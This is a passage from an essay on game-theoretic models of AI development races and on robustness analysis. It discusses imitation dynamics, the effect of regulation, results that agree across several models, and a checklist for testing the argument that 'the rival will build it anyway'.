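| 67% to 78% | Stag hunt | Carelessness | Care |
| Above 78% | Stag hunt | Care | Care |

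The last two rows show what changing the method adds. Imitation favours the risk-dominant equilibrium of the stag hunt, which changes from carelessness to care at 78%. Regulation that enforces safety lowers the teams' earnings in the first row and helps them in the two middle rows. In the last row, the teams would mostly be careful without it.

In a very long race, earnings from each step matter more than the distant prize, and the advice can reverse. Suppose each step brings in 4 to share, safety costs a team 1, and a careless team has a 50% chance of being found out and earning nothing from that step. With a 10% chance of a setback, two careless teams earn an average of 1.35 each per step, while two careful teams earn 1 each. Careful play still tends to spread, because a careful team takes the full 4 when its rival is found out. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking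 in such cases.

That advice depends on their measure of welfare, the average payoff of the teams. When they extend the model to shared setbacks, the harm still falls only on those in the race. Someone worried about the public would need to add the public's losses before using the result, and a large enough loss could make care the better outcome at much lower levels of risk.

Han and colleagues also tried adding more teams. In the short race, regulation then helped over a wider range, and the range where care spreads by itself disappeared, because a single careless team in a larger group is enough to win. In a follow-up paper, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) changed which teams compete with each other. Placing the teams on a grid made almost no difference. But when a few teams had far more connections than the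 rest, carelessness became much less common and there was less need for regulation.

Imitation is a reasonable assumption for companies that can watch many competitors over many product releases. It is harder to apply to two governments that may race to superintelligence only once, since neither can copy a strategy that worked in an earlier race. For the argument about China, the model is therefore more useful for warning that the players may not reach mutual restraint, even when it is an equilibrium, than for forecasting what they will do.

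### When several models agree

*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), by the biologist Richard Levins, makes the classic case for using several models. Levins thought that no manageable model could maximize generality, realism and precision at once, so it was hard to tell whether a result came from the important parts of a model or from its simplifications. He proposed studying the same problem with models that simplified it in different ways, so that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." If the models agreed, he called the result a "robust theorem".

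Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, explain which simplifications to vary. They divide a model's assumptions into three kinds:

- **Substantial assumptions** describe the causes that the modeller wants to study, such as rivals sharing a danger.
- **Galilean assumptions** set other causes aside, such as domestic politics.
- **Tractability assumptions** are there only to make the mathematics manageable, such as a straight line where the true relationship is unknown.

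A conclusion is doubtful if it depends on a tractability assumption, which is one made only to keep the model easy to solve. Kuorikoski and colleagues follow a method from the philosopher Michael Weisberg. It involves finding a result that several models share, identifying the structure they have in common, stating how that structure is connected to the result, and checking whether the connection holds when the numbers in the models change.

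The simplified version of Grace's case is a good place to try this. She uses an S-shaped curve to turn relative effort into a chance of winning, but nobody knows the true rule, so the table compares two simple alternatives. In one, the chance falls in proportion to safety effort. In the other, it equals your share of all the capability work, as in a lottery contest.

| Safety work that carries over | Best share of effort on safety, proportional rule | Best share of effort on safety, lottery rule |
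|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 82% |
| 25% | 59% | 64% |
| None | 33% | 47% |

The conclusion "put everything into safety" depends on the rule, even at Grace's figure of 50%. The weaker conclusion, "don't put everything into speed," holds in all six cases, so it is a much safer one to take from her example.

The table can't show whether the assumptions that all six cases share are true. In each case, the rival keeps racing whatever you do and uses your safety work if it can. In *Buyer beware* (2011), the philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argue that this problem is general, because modellers never replace all their false assumptions and their models are rarely independent. Agreement between models may therefore come from a shared mistake. They think robustness analysis is useful for discovering ideas but doesn't confirm them.

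Levins himself had described a result of this kind. In two models, species that could breed faster had smaller populations on average. But both models also made faster-breeding populations crash faster when they grew too large, an assumption nobody had intended. Adding predators to the simpler model could reverse the result. Suppose the environment can support 100 animals and predators take 10% of the population a year. The population settles at 50 if its maximum growth rate is 20% a year, and at 80 if the rate is 50%.

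In *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) accept that agreement between models isn't empirical evidence, and that it is worth little unless the substantial assumptions are fairly realistic. But they reject the demand that modellers remove every false assumption, which no model could meet. They argue that showing that a result doesn't depend on one doubtful assumption still gives somewhat more reason to trust the result, especially when different researchers have tried to make it fail.

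Philosophers still disagree about how much more. *The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris, 2021) argues that models can't have the kind of independence that the 2010 paper relied on. *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* (Lehtinen, forthcoming) responds to the further objection that a model's assumptions already fix its consequences, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing by deriving them. Lehtinen replies that real modellers aren't perfect reasoners. When they derive a result without an assumption that seemed necessary, they learn that the assumption wasn't needed and can be more confident that the remaining ones matter.

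If the assumption in doubt is that each state is a single player with fixed payoffs, ten AI strategy models that share it provide little more support than one. A single model with divided governments would be a better test. The same applies to the argument about China, where some possible conclusions did better than others.

| Conclusion from "the rival will build it anyway" | How it fared |
|---|---|
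| Racing is better than stopping alone | Holds with the original numbers, but fails if racing adds more than about 11 percentage points of danger, if the chance of winning is below 28%, or if losing to a safe rival is slightly better than a joint pause |
| Racing at full speed is best | Fails if pacing lowers the danger enough to make up for a smaller chance of winning |
| There is no point in seeking an agreement | Doesn't follow, because an offer to stop together can be combined with racing |

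### A checklist

1. Write down who the players are, what they can do, what each outcome is worth to them, who moves when, and what they know.
2. Find the inequality that decides the conclusion, and work out how far each number can move before the answer changes.
3. For each number, say whose belief it is. Check whether a rival with the same beliefs would do what the argument predicts.
4. Change one assumption at a time, then change the most doubtful ones together.
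5. Add a third player, divide a state into the people who make its decisions, and let racing change the payoffs.
6. Add the moves that real players have, such as pacing, making a conditional offer or sharing safety work.
7. Try a different type of model, including one in which players don't calculate their best move.
8. List the assumptions that all the models share, and look for evidence about those first.
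9. Keep only the conclusions that survive, and state the conditions under which they fail.
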